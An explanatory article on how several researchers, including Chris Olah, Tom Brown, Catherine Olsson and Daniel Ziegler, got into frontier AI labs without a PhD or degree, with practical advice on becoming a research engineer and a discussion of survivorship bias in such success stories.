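# Entering frontier AI labs to work on safety without a degree or a PhD

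## How Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson got into AI labs

AI safety is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of this work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several well-known people in the field got into these labs without a PhD, including Chris Olah, who has no degree. Research careers in most sciences begin with a doctorate, though, and many people who want to work on safety assume that the labs require one.

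80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has made podcast episodes about people who joined AI labs without a degree or a PhD, including *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* and Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018). The latter features Catherine Olsson, who left a PhD and was soon working at OpenAI. Tom Brown came to OpenAI from startups at about the same time. People disagree about whether others can follow these routes or whether the three are just visible exceptions. Either way, it helps to know what background each of them had when a lab hired them.

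### Engineers and scientists

Labs hire for research under two main titles. Research scientists choose research questions and lead the work on them, and have traditionally held PhDs. Research engineers build and run the experiments, and many of these jobs do not require a PhD.

In practice, the scientist and engineer jobs overlap a good deal. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that a person's title often only roughly reflects their strengths when they joined. Daniel Ziegler, the other guest on the episode and then a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, estimated that maybe 75% of the work is shared. He said both scientists and engineers write new models, run experiments on them, tune them and fix bugs, while scientists also keep up with the literature and come up with new directions. Ziegler mostly implemented scientists' ideas, but he often decided himself which experiment to run next.

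Labs also hire general software engineers, who may know no machine learning. Ziegler's team had just opened a role like this in 2018, for tasks such as building a website to collect training data from people. Brown and Olsson both entered on the engineering side, while Olah took a more unusual route.

### Chris Olah

Olah belonged to HackLab, a community technology workshop in Toronto. Around the time of the G20 summit there in June 2010, police raided another member's home, took his hobby chemistry and electronics lab for a bomb workshop and charged him. Olah, then in his first year at university, went to the bail hearings. The next year he took time off to attend the whole trial, which ended in acquittal, and he never returned to university. He was 18 when he left, according to the Wikipedia article *Chris Olah*, which cites an interview in *Wired*.

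During long lulls in the court case, Olah designed 3D printers, then started a company with a friend to write open-source software for designing printable objects. He applied on the basis of this work for a Thiel Fellowship, the investor Peter Thiel's programme for people under 20. Business Wire's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows* lists Olah, then 19, with a plan to use 3D printing to reduce scarcity. At a Singularity Summit panel that autumn, *Olah, Deming & Other Thiel Fellows*, the moderator said the fellowship offered $100,000 over two years, with mentorship, for leaving college to do something else.

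Olah told 80,000 Hours that the money itself mattered less than its effect on the adults around him, who had been unsupportive but "totally came around" once somebody gave him $100,000. He also presented the choice to them as reversible, since he could do this for two years and still return to university.

After about a year, Olah dropped 3D printing for machine learning. Michael Nielsen, whom he knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar series to try out the material. Alex Krizhevsky's 2012 image-recognition results had just shown how well large neural networks could work, and the field was about to grow quickly. Olah's main collaborator on the printing software had dropped out. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had also told him over dinner that the printing project did not seem valuable, though it looked like a great way to develop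 skills. The comment annoyed Olah at the time, but he was later grateful for it.

Karnofsky was at that dinner through Dario Amodei, then a graduate student and a friend of Olah's, who later co-founded Anthropic with him. Olah knew Amodei before he had any job in the field. It is hard to know how much weight to give this connection, and Olah does not credit Amodei with getting him into Google.

Olah credits Nielsen, who he says treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah then began writing to research groups, asking to visit. When Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher in Montreal, put out a call for PhD students, Olah spent about a week writing an email asking to be considered. Bengio accepted him even though he had no undergraduate degree, but Olah did not go. He was visiting groups and giving talks on his own research, whose results he describes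 as "very modestly interesting". After one of these talks, at Google, a senior engineer there named Jeff Dean offered him an internship.

The internship was at Google Brain, the company's deep learning research group, which then had about 30 people and has since become part of Google DeepMind. The other interns were PhD students much older than Olah, and several colleagues had children his age. His internship lasted two years before he became a full-time employee. He worked on generative models and contributed a little to TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. He spent most of his time trying to work out what was happening inside neural networks, a question very few people were then studying, and writing blog posts about it.

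Olah skipped the degree, but he spent between two and a half and three years under experienced researchers, counting both his time with Nielsen and the internship. That is about half the six years a PhD might have taken Ziegler. Olah agreed with the interviewer that the internship had partly stood in for formal training.

Not having a degree made it harder for Olah to get a US work visa. He spent the fellowship in Canada because he had no visa to live in the United States, and he says that almost all American work visas require an undergraduate degree. He eventually got a visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which does not require one. He later led interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic.

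### Tom Brown

Brown's route began much more conventionally. The Org's directory profile *Tom Brown* lists a master of engineering degree from MIT in computer science and in brain and cognitive sciences. He then worked at several startups. Friends of his had founded the first, and he was co-founder and chief technology officer of the last, Grouper, which arranged drinks between groups of friends.

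He turned towards AI after a few friends suggested to him that it might reach human level within the next 50 years. He thought the idea sounded crazy, but also that if it did happen it would be the most important thing ever to happen to humanity, and he decided to leave ordinary engineering and see whether he could help. IANS, an Indian news agency, reported this account, which he gave at a public event in September 2026.

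Tom Brown was an unlikely candidate for research. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a machine-made summary of an interview Brown gave to the startup investor Y Combinator, mentions friends who doubted the plan and a B-minus in linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that neural networks use most. After Grouper, he built an art car for the Burning Man festival. He then spent six months taking online courses in machine learning, studying the underlying mathematics, and doing projects on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. According to the summary, he needed those months before he could consider contributing to the field.

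Summify dates his turn to AI research to 2015, but at the 2026 event he said he began studying in 2014, about a year before OpenAI started. The 2015 date fits the rest of the story better, because OpenAI opened in December 2015 and six months of study begun in 2014 would have ended before then. Perhaps he started reading in 2014 and cleared his calendar for it the following year.

When OpenAI was still tiny, Brown, who knew some of the people there, asked whether he could be of use. He told the 2026 audience that he joined as "one of the first 20 employees, basically, to do engineering work". He first helped turn the computer game StarCraft into a training environment for AI systems.

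Working in startups was good preparation for a job like that. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said that its engineers ranged from people who ran the computing infrastructure to people who worked on the learning systems. Those who did best at infrastructure, he added, had often run large systems at a startup or in production. Olsson, who later worked with Brown, told Wiblin and Harris that he was one of the more successful research engineers she knew. She connected this with his years of building web startups, where he had to try things, see what happened and change them quickly. Research code has to be easy to change and to check by eye, she said, and exhaustive testing matters less than it does in a commercial product. On this view, Brown already had skills that OpenAI wanted, and his six months of study added machine learning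 to them.

He later moved to Google Brain, returned to OpenAI to lead the engineering of the language model GPT-3, and co-founded Anthropic.

### Catherine Olsson

Olsson also studied at MIT, with a double major in computer science and in brain and cognitive sciences. She then began a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University. The lab and the project were good, but she was unhappy for a long time without knowing why. She later told Wiblin and Harris that the work was too solitary, the feedback was too slow, and she wasn't trying to bring about any particular result in the world. She would have left after two years, but the university was strict about leaves of absence, so she stayed a third year and left with a master's degree.

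She expected the change to mean a duller job, perhaps data science at a company she did not care about. In the spring of 2016, while still deciding, she wrote to several places, including OpenAI. She knew Brockman, who had also been at MIT, just well enough to ask whether his new company had any jobs. It was hiring software engineers.

Catherine Olsson had an MIT background and an acquaintance at OpenAI, but the lab still gave her a trial project before hiring her. She spent afternoons and evenings building a programming interface for one of its tools, and the trial went well. She then moved to San Francisco without a firm offer, hoping to join OpenAI but keeping other openings in mind, and OpenAI hired her. When asked why she was hired, she cited her willingness to join something that was still taking shape and her ability to write working code for a system she had never seen before.

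Olsson had not trained in machine learning, and she mentions no period of private study like Brown's. Her first project was Universe, an attempt to turn any computer game into a training environment for AI agents. Researchers never widely adopted it. Olsson thinks this was partly because the games ran only in real time, while progress depended on running them much faster. She also blames the games' uneven quality, which made it hard to know exactly what signal an agent was learning from.

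She moved to OpenAI's project on Dota 2, a team strategy game, just as it was starting, and built the system that measured how good the agents were. An agent that learns by playing copies of itself wins about half its games however good it gets, so its win rate doesn't show whether it is improving. Her system saved agents from different stages of training, had them play one another, and ranked them by how often they won.

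From there she went to Google Brain as a research software engineer, on a team under Ian Goodfellow that studied how small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a machine learning model. She ran her own project and helped with other people's, though she said she was still working on choosing a research direction alone. She described the engineering route for others in her guide *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). By August 2022, when she appeared on The Gradient Podcast's *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (2022), she was working on interpretability at Anthropic.

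### The three side by side

| | Degree | Prior experience | Mentor or contact | Study time | First lab job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | None | 3D printing and open-source design software; Thiel Fellowship | Michael Nielsen, then Jeff Dean | Six to twelve months with Nielsen | Intern at Google Brain for two years, then full-time |
| Tom Brown | Master of engineering, MIT | Several startups, the last as co-founder | People he knew at OpenAI | Six months | Engineer at OpenAI |
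| Catherine Olsson | Double major, MIT; master's from her PhD programme | Three years of a neuroscience PhD | Greg Brockman | None mentioned; a part-time trial for OpenAI | Software engineer at OpenAI |

Only Olah lacked a degree. Brown and Olsson are examples only of getting in without a doctorate, and both had studied the same two subjects at one of the world's best-known technical universities. Olah also had credentials, if the term includes any third party's recognition of ability. He had won a selective fellowship by the time he was looking for a place in a lab, and Bengio offered him a PhD place at some point during that search. None of the three cases shows what happens to someone with neither a degree nor another credential of this kind.

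None of these first jobs (last column) was a safety role, meaning a job whose main purpose is to make AI systems behave as intended or to check whether they do. Brown and Olsson worked on computer games. Olsson had friends who worried about AI's long-term effects, but she also said openly that deep learning looked like a good bet for pay and prestige. She began to steer her career by those long-term effects only after she arrived and saw how few people were thinking hard about them. Olah's work at Google Brain is closer to safety, since labs now treat interpretability as part of it. He lists both safety and curiosity among his reasons for doing it.

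All three turned to safety research after joining a lab. While at Google Brain, Olah co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early list of research questions. Brown co-authored a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind on training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour, which Ziegler described as past work of OpenAI's safety team. Olsson moved into robustness research when she joined Goodfellow's group, though she said there was "really not much happening" at Google Brain if safety meant the work of people who use that word.

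In 2016 an engineer may have had no other way into safety work at an AI lab. Ziegler, who joined OpenAI's safety team in 2018, said he was its first research engineer.

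## The view that demonstrated work can replace a degree

Ziegler had spent only about six weeks working seriously on machine learning before he applied to OpenAI. His is one of the clearest cases for the view that demonstrated work can replace a degree.

The argument is that labs need people who can turn the mathematics in a paper into a running program, work out why it performs badly, and fix it. People can practise these tasks at home and show an employer the results. A degree is useful to an employer mainly as evidence that someone can probably do the work, so it adds less when the employer can look at the work itself. A good portfolio of code, papers, explanations or other work may therefore replace a degree.

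Demonstrated work can't replace a degree in every profession. Olah told 80,000 Hours that nobody could practise law on demonstrated work alone, and that he would be nervous about a doctor without a medical degree. In machine learning, he said, most institutions care mainly about impressive results. One university even encouraged him to apply for a professorship.

### From software engineer to research engineer

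Olsson turned the idea into a series of steps in her November 2018 guide. Safety teams were small then and several were hiring engineers, so the guide is partly a historical document, but it is unusually specific about what applicants had to be able to do.

Olsson began with the entry conditions. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree in computer science or another technical field, "or comparable experience", and had to be good enough at software engineering to pass a Google interview. They also needed an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. "Comparable experience" leaves room for someone without a degree, but the Google interview is a hard test. Olsson was writing for people who could already program well, and she did not explain how to reach that level.

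She told engineers who met the conditions that they might be ready to apply straight away for the jobs that required no machine learning. Research engineering jobs took more preparation. She suggested first reading two blog posts about how machine learning differs from ordinary programming, to find out whether the daily work appealed to them. They could then learn the basics of machine learning in a few hours a week from an online course, or at work by asking a manager for time to try it on an existing project.

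The main step was to spend at least 200 hours, or five full working weeks, writing and debugging machine learning algorithms. Olsson took the figure from people who had already followed this route, and she expected those with less experience to need longer. The learner would choose a branch of machine learning that mattered to the lab, read a few dozen of the main papers in that branch, and rewrite a few of the algorithms from their papers until they performed as reported. The learner did not have to do original research or work on a safety topic, and Olsson thought well-known algorithms were probably better for learning. The practice would also give them something to point to in an interview.

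Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that before applying, people should email the team they hope to join and describe how they plan to spend their time, because people outside a lab tend to greatly overestimate how much they need to know, and someone inside might cross out half the plan. She most often saw people fail by reading a great deal without a particular job in mind. She advised them to replace a goal like learning reinforcement learning with one like getting a particular algorithm to play Atari games, because then they could tell whether they had achieved it.

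Finally, the person applied, naming a research area that the lab worked on. Anyone who could not get a safety job could take another machine learning job, or a year-long residency at a company such as Google or Facebook, and move into safety work later.

Parts of the guide are out of date. It lists vacancies from 2018 and a grant scheme from the same period for people who need money while they study. Most researchers have since left TensorFlow, which Olsson treated as the standard tool, for rival software. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to the guide saying that newcomers did not need as much knowledge of AI safety as it implied. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in 80,000 Hours' *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025) that machine learning skills matter a bit less to labs than they did, because fewer people train their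 own models and more work on pieces of very large training runs. Olsson's advice to ask a team what it needs before studying doesn't depend on any of these details.

### Six weeks of practice

Ziegler is the worked example in Olsson's guide. In January 2018 he was a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Ziegler and a housemate worked on the list full time for about six weeks.

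They read 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it, for a total of 40 to 60 hours. That would be a sixth to a quarter of six ordinary 40-hour weeks, but some of their weeks were much longer, with 12-hour days. They spent most of the remaining time on code.

They implemented a handful of the algorithms, spending 2 to 10 days on each. They tried each algorithm on something easy first and then on harder tasks, from balancing a pole on a moving cart to playing the Atari game Breakout. They stopped working on some algorithms once the program more or less worked. They took one, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), much further and tried to match the performance of OpenAI's published reference version.

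A single bug in PPO set them back a week, Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris. Their agent kept losing the variety in its choices too early, and the part of the program that should have prevented this seemed to have no effect. When they turned that part up as far as it would go and the agent still behaved the same way, they knew the bug was there. A TensorFlow function was failing to pass the learning signal back through one of its inputs.

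Their scores were also far below those of OpenAI's version. When they compared the two programs, they found differences in how each prepared the game's images, such as how it turned them grey and combined successive frames. These small details mattered even more than the bugs they had fixed. They eventually came close to OpenAI's results, though Ziegler said they never quite matched them.

He then interviewed at OpenAI and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and both offered him a job. He admitted that his knowledge was still "pretty shaky" and that he had glossed over some of the basics in the interviews.

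Six weeks is very quick, but Ziegler started with several advantages. He had a computer science degree from MIT, where he helped with research proving that a file system would never lose data. Stanford had admitted him to a PhD in machine learning, which he left after two weeks. He also knew people at OpenAI and could afford to take a couple of months to try.

Ziegler's case therefore suggests that a trained computer scientist can do without a separate qualification in machine learning, but it doesn't show that six weeks of practice can replace a degree. He thinks OpenAI hired him mostly because he did well in the interviews. But he added that the lab first has to believe, from an applicant's background, that they are reasonably likely to be able to do the work. His MIT degree and place at Stanford presumably helped with that.

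### What a reimplementation tells an employer

Reimplementing a paper is a good test partly because the new program's score can be compared with the one the paper reports.

Reproducing a paper's results is also hard in the same way as the job. An engineer can usually trace an ordinary program step by step until it goes wrong, but machine learning code often runs without any error and learns badly. Olsson pointed out that there may be no single line where a number goes from right to wrong. Papers also leave out crucial details, such as how the researchers scaled their data. Somebody who gets close to the published score has probably found several hidden faults and persisted through a lot of frustration. OpenAI's interviews tested much the same skills, since Ziegler said that candidates for research engineering jobs had to write a good deal of machine learning code and talk about the subject.

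The time someone takes to implement a paper is less informative. Wiblin quoted a suggestion by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that a good research engineer should be able to implement a model from a paper within a set number of hours. Ziegler found it hard to name a number because papers and the standards people aim for vary so much. Olsson remembered an OpenAI engineer who took a month to debug one algorithm. She also said that she had never implemented PPO herself and was doing fine, so having implemented a particular algorithm should not be treated as an entry requirement.

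Being able to explain a program is stronger evidence of skill than having finished it. Ziegler and Olsson both recommended studying other people's published code, but an applicant could copy that code without understanding it, and AI-written code has made this problem worse. An interviewer can check whether the applicant understands the program by asking why it prepares its data in a certain way, or what the applicant tried when it failed.

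### The shortage of engineers

Like Ziegler, Brockman was a programmer who taught himself machine learning in 2018. In *How I became a machine learning practitioner* (2019), he described spending three months on it. He had wanted to learn since OpenAI began, but kept putting it off because his software skills were always in demand. In 2017 he tried a machine learning project for the Dota bot, but kept finding small bugs that had been corrupting his results. A colleague soon did better without his code, and Brockman never tried machine learning on Dota again.

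In November 2018 he set aside three months and decided to build a chatbot. He studied the language sections of a course that OpenAI had written for its trainees, and trained two language models of his own. Then he adapted GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, which was very slow at producing long messages. To speed it up, he had to make changes throughout the model. He threw away several attempts, but by the time he got it working a few days later, he understood how the whole model worked.

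Brockman's story is quite good evidence about learning, because he had spent three years surrounded by experts without becoming one and made progress once he practised. We can infer almost nothing from it about hiring, because he was already a co-founder of OpenAI. After the three months, two of its leading researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, agreed to advise him. He also wrote that software engineers in OpenAI's training programmes had shown him that a few months of self-study could be enough if they knew linear algebra and probability well. Those engineers are closer to an ordinary applicant than he was, though OpenAI had selected them and he gave no figures.

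Labs had their own reason to overlook a missing qualification, as they couldn't find enough engineers. The 2022 note on Olsson's guide says the need seemed even greater than in 2018, and cites a 2021 post by Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic. By 2021, the language model GPT-3 had given safety researchers a real system to experiment on. Such experiments ran on hundreds of thousands of lines of custom software or more, and Jones said a shortage of great engineers was holding back Anthropic's safety work.

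Jones suggested that people should apply if they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. The only firm requirements were to be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. Jones also noted that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, with Tom Brown listed first.

Jones knew the work and chose the test because it resembled what engineers at Anthropic did all day, though an appeal for recruits will naturally sound encouraging. Such an opening may not last. When Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that the path might be shorter than people expect, she added "at least right now, in 2018", because a few safety teams then had problems that engineers could start on immediately.

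### Showing research ability

The ability to choose good research questions is harder to show. A project may take months to succeed or fail, so an employer cannot test for this ability in an afternoon. That may be one reason research scientist jobs have traditionally gone to people with PhDs. Google nevertheless gave Olah the research scientist title, which appears beside his name in Olah and Satyanarayan's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018).

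Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had been neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning. But very few people had both skills, and for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining them. He advises people to look for a useful overlap between skills that are rarely learned together, because they will face much less competition there than in any skill universities already teach. Finding a useful overlap takes some judgement.

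Olah's blog showed what he could do with this combination. It explains many parts of the subject, including how neural networks recognise images and how they learn from their errors. One post, about a type of network for handling text and other sequences, has been read several million times. A clear explanation is good evidence of understanding, because any expert who reads it can see the gaps. The blog did not get him into Google, and he wrote many of the posts after he joined. But his reputation soon stopped depending on his education. PhD students at Google assumed he had a doctorate, called him "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his interns.

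Olah also put a lot of effort into emailing researchers he did not know. He says 99% of the cold emails he receives are terrible, so a good one stands out. Several of his own, like the one to Bengio, took him a week. Many of his most successful emails were only a few paragraphs long, but he had read five of the recipient's papers before writing. He recommends writing to somebody a little less famous whose work you really want to join.

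In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah separates technique from taste, the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them. Taste develops slowly because a researcher may have to finish a project to find out whether the idea was any good. His shortcut is to list ideas and ask a mentor to rate each from one to ten. If the researcher and mentor disagree, they can discuss it or run the experiment. Olah concedes that this feedback is usually worse than the result of trying the idea, but there is far more of it. He also says he is "hardly an expert".

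Technique is skill at carrying out the work, and he thinks people learn it best through pair programming, where two people work on the same code together. A chemistry student can watch how others handle equipment, but programmers mostly work on their own screens, so a beginner can miss basic habits that nobody thinks to explain.

Both methods need someone else who is already good at research. Olah had Michael Nielsen and then his colleagues at Google. A university is one place to find such people, and Olah tells almost everyone who asks that they should go to one.

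Nanda is a more recent example of someone who leads research without a PhD. His highest degree is an undergraduate one. He had planned to take a master's, but the pandemic made that less attractive, and he spent a year doing three internships at different AI safety labs instead. Olah then offered him a job at Anthropic as the fourth member of its interpretability team. Nanda later joined Google DeepMind as an ordinary researcher. A few months after that, his team's leader stepped down and he took over.

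Nanda told 80,000 Hours that labs look above all for engineering skill and proven research ability. He described a paper as "kind of a portable credential", because good work counts wherever its author did it. Strictly speaking, a paper is part of a portfolio rather than a credential, and it helps only if somebody at the lab has time to judge it. Nanda acknowledged that people often rely on shortcuts, and that a PhD from a prestigious lab makes them more likely to look at a candidate. But when strangers email him, he is often more interested to hear that they helped with a paper or contributed to widely used software than that they belong to a particular lab.

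Nanda sees a PhD mainly as a place to learn, and thinks students should feel free to leave when something better comes along. He persuaded one student, Josh Engels, to leave his PhD a few years early and join his team. But he thinks a PhD is often the better training for people who want to start new lines of research, because PhD students can often work on whatever they like, which managers in industry allow less often.

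## The view that these careers are survivorship anecdotes

Olah, Brown, Olsson, Ziegler and Nanda took different routes, but each got a job at a lab. People who tried something similar and failed rarely appear on podcasts. Anyone who judges this career path by these five people therefore risks survivorship bias, the error of considering only those who succeeded because those who failed are less visible.

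A critic can object that these stories, even if every fact in them is true, leave out the base rate, which is the share of people trying a path who succeed. The details they emphasize, such as six weeks of practice or a carefully written email, may also have had little to do with the result.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, 1,000 people study machine learning for six months and then apply to labs. Labs hire 10 of them, and a podcaster interviews those 10. Listeners hear only success stories, although labs hired just 1% of the applicants.

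Suppose also that all ten say they reimplemented several papers. Whether this is useful advice depends on what the other 990 did. If they all reimplemented papers too, the habit can't explain why labs chose these ten. If only 90 of them did, then 10 of the 100 people with the habit got jobs, compared with none of the 900 without it. The interviews would sound the same in both cases, so comparing the ten with one another cannot show which of their habits mattered.

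*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that writers often select the feature as well as the people. In its imaginary population, 17 people succeed and six of them share some feature. A writer who picks five of the 17 can include four who have the feature, which makes it look typical of success even though most successful people lack it. The podcast episodes on Olah and Olsson have this problem, because 80,000 Hours presented the two as people who got in without the usual degree. The episodes can't show that such people are common, even among those whom labs hire.

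Successes alone can sometimes be informative. By Bayes' theorem, if a feature is more common among successful people than in the whole population, people with the feature are more likely to succeed than people without it. But as Lifchits and colleagues note, this requires a representative sample of successes and reliable knowledge of the whole population. A few podcast guests are not a representative sample, and their stories don't show how common their features are in the whole population.

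Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to protect people from it. Lifchits and colleagues asked people to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar startup. Some first saw five successful companies, each with the name of a founder who had graduated. Others saw the same companies with the names of co-founders who had dropped out. All 857 people in the final analysis who saw one of these lists had confirmed that they understood the examples were one-sided. Yet 87% of those who saw graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts. Most were at least fairly confident in their bets, and many came up with reasons, such as that graduates are persistent or dropouts are creative.

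Among people who saw no examples, 47% bet on the graduate, so the dropout examples moved opinion by only 15 percentage points. The bonus for a winning bet was also only one dollar, and people may think harder about leaving university than about a bet that small. However, the participants saw only a list of names, which is much less persuasive than a two-hour interview with someone likeable.

### What one case can prove

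Olah's career shows that a degree isn't necessary to be hired as a researcher at a leading lab, and it would show this even if 10,000 others had failed. Brown's and Olsson's careers show the same about PhDs. Olah also told 80,000 Hours that a number of other people at the labs lacked the usual credentials. He named Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model and has no PhD.

These cases would look the same whether the odds of success were one in ten or one in 10,000. A writer for Fortune (2025) claimed that several successful former Thiel fellows "prove that dropping out can result in serious success". They do prove that it's possible, but a student deciding whether to drop out needs to know how often dropouts succeed.

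### The Thiel Fellowship as a substitute credential

Critics also argue that people like Olah had credentials, though unusual ones. Olah had a Thiel Fellowship, which accepted between 5% and 6% of applicants for its first class in 2011. Xconomy's *Thiel Foundation Names New Class of College Dropout-Entrepreneurs* (2015) puts the number of applicants at 430, correcting an earlier figure after the foundation checked its records. The Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces Inaugural Class of 20 Under 20 Thiel Fellows* gives the number of winners as 24, despite the programme's name.

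Olah was one of 20 people in the second class. According to the foundation's announcement on Business Wire, nearly a thousand people had applied so far, which leaves roughly 550 for his year, so just under 4% got in. By 2015 there were 2,800 applicants for 20 places, or 0.7%.

Alana Ackerson, the foundation's chief executive, told Xconomy that the one trait successful candidates shared was having already launched a project of their own. One member of Olah's class had made a flashcard app with over 1.5 million downloads, and Olah was already building his design software. The fellowship went to people with unusually good portfolios, so it's hard to separate the effect of the award from that of their earlier work.

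A Thiel Fellowship may matter most to people who have no other way of showing that they are unusual. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, about a memoir by Michael Gibson, who helped run the fellowship, describes the problem as adverse selection. Most people without a degree could not get into college, could not afford it or did not finish. Employers who know nothing else about an able person who chose to skip college will assume the worst. The fellowship marks its holder as an exception. The review also notes that it does not help average students, whom Thiel himself rejects.

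Olah only partly agreed when Wiblin suggested that the fellowship had replaced the signal a university provides. He most valued the reassurance it gave the people who cared about him. He doesn't say that the award impressed Google or Bengio, and we don't know how much it counted with them, but it gave him two years to change fields and study with Nielsen.

EdSurge (2015), citing the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reported that six of the first 83 fellows had returned to university and two had left the programme early. By 2024, about a quarter of the 271 fellows had gone back to finish their degrees, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened After Peter Thiel Paid 271 Students to Drop Out*. The earlier figure is probably lower because many of the 83 had only just finished the programme or were still on it.

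Returning to college was not necessarily a failure. Yale Daily News reported that David Luan, one of four Yale students in the first class, re-enrolled and graduated. Thiel said that those who went back got more out of college after starting a business, and that the other 75% "didn't need a college degree". The second claim is hard to check without a comparison group. Applicants who narrowly missed an award would make a good one, but none of these reports includes their outcomes.

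Thiel doesn't think the programme could grow much. He said that a larger one would take in "a lot more people who aren't quite ready", and that he and his colleagues aren't skilled at developing such people. Critics had made a similar point from the start. *Peter Thiel gives $100,000 each for 24 youths to skip college* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2011) suggested that the fellows might be exceptions and added that "the failures are lost to history". A writer for the trade publication Higher Ed Dive thought the fellows hardly represented entrepreneurs who drop out, because they also got money, industry connections and the prestige of selection.

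Newer substitutes for a degree may not be accepted as widely. Axios' *Tech's new pitch for college* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Alex Karp and Thiel are urging young people to skip college, and that some technology executives are building their own alternatives. Critics told Axios that such programmes may prepare people for jobs at one company but not elsewhere.

### Degrees and friends

Brown, Olsson and Ziegler all had MIT degrees and knew people at OpenAI, and Brown had also led technology at a startup. A good degree or a friend at the lab can get an applicant as far as an interview or a trial.

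Olsson's background seems to have got her the trial project at OpenAI, and her code helped get her the job. But an equally good programmer with no degree and no acquaintance at OpenAI might never have received the trial, in which case their work would have gone unseen rather than been rejected.

### Small labs and early bets

All of them also arrived early. Google Brain had about 30 people when Olah joined, and Brown was among OpenAI's first 20 employees. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the field was easier to get into because it was much smaller and growing fast for its size. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that her message to Brockman was "really fantastic timing". Ziegler joined two years later, but the safety team he joined had about six people, and Nanda was the fourth member of his team at Anthropic.

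Small groups can hire informally. Jeff Dean offered Olah an internship after hearing him give a talk, which is harder to imagine at a company with a large recruiting department. In 2013, a growing lab also had few people with doctorates in deep learning to choose from.

Timing can't explain why these particular people got in, since everyone else interested in machine learning lived through the same years. The timing was also partly their own choice. Olah compares research to a market, where a researcher can work on what everybody agrees is important or try to "beat the market" by finding something others undervalue. He bet on understanding the inside of neural networks when hardly anyone else was trying to.

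This is good advice for someone with good judgement, but it is also subject to survivorship bias. People who bet years on a neglected topic that stayed neglected aren't usually asked about their careers. Olah had already lost one such bet, on 3D printing, and could absorb the loss because he was 20 and had a fellowship.

### Who can afford to try

Ziegler could manage a couple of months without pay and Brown took six, which many people can't afford to do. In her guide for 80,000 Hours, Olsson told readers without enough savings to consider a grant, but the scheme she named was not open at the time.

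Money also gives people time to make mistakes. Paul Gu, another of the Yale fellows, told Yale Daily News that he had spent his first six months "drifting from idea to idea". He had $100,000 to live on and later co-founded the lending company Upstart. Someone with only six months of savings would have had to stop at that point.

Olah is much more cautious about his own path than the people who cite it. He thinks almost everyone who emails him about university should go. He told 80,000 Hours that working alone takes a lot of self-discipline, which many people find they lack when nobody sets them deadlines. He suggests considering whether someone has already completed a large personal project unprompted and is "in a privileged enough position" to support themselves. Many of the fellows he saw thrive had done such a project, and some had finished an undergraduate degree before they were 20.

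This is slightly better evidence than most success stories, since Olah could compare the fellows who thrived with others who did not. But all of them had won the same competition, and he says he isn't well placed to advise people who are very different from him. He also says he did not understand at the time how much easier university makes friendships and romantic relationships for a young person, and that he missed a lot of that.

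In a 2020 essay on whether to go to university, Olah describes countersignalling, or showing strength by leaving out the usual signs of it. The lack of a degree counts against a researcher until people know they are good, for example from a famous blog, after which it can make them more impressive. People whom strangers tend to underestimate probably have to prove more before the missing degree starts to help.

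### Checking the 2018 prediction

An account of how an employer judged someone's work is more useful than the fact that they got the job. Ziegler's interviews tested whether he could quickly write machine learning code that worked. Readers can test themselves on this, however many other applicants failed. But they still won't know how many people passed such a test and got no offer. Ziegler and Olsson were also guessing why OpenAI chose them, and the people who made the decision would know better.

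Ziegler and Olsson went further and said in 2018 that they expected others could repeat their path. They made this prediction before anyone could pick out the people who succeeded. To check it, someone would have to find the people who set out to follow Olsson's guide and count how many applied and how many got jobs. Finding a few who succeeded would show that the path could be repeated, but not how often it works.

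In the introduction to the same episode, Wiblin asked listeners to fill in a survey if 80,000 Hours had changed their career plans or otherwise helped them, because the organisation was trying to measure its effects. Someone who spent 200 hours on algorithms and heard nothing back has less reason to reply than someone with good news. The 200-hour figure may also be too low, because Olsson based it on people who had already made the switch.

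Published accounts by people who tried this route and were turned down are hard to find. The closest is perhaps John Marbach's interview in Wake Forest Magazine's *Why I Came Back* (2015). Marbach left university on a Thiel Fellowship, worked on business ideas for a year, then returned and gave up the remaining $50,000. Even he had won a fellowship, and he was trying to start a company, so his story is weak evidence of how an unknown applicant to an AI lab would fare.

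Failing to get a lab job may not be a disaster, either. Someone who followed Olsson's advice and took another machine learning job instead would count as a failure in the invented example, but might be happy with how the six months turned out.

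## What the evidence on hiring says about the disagreement

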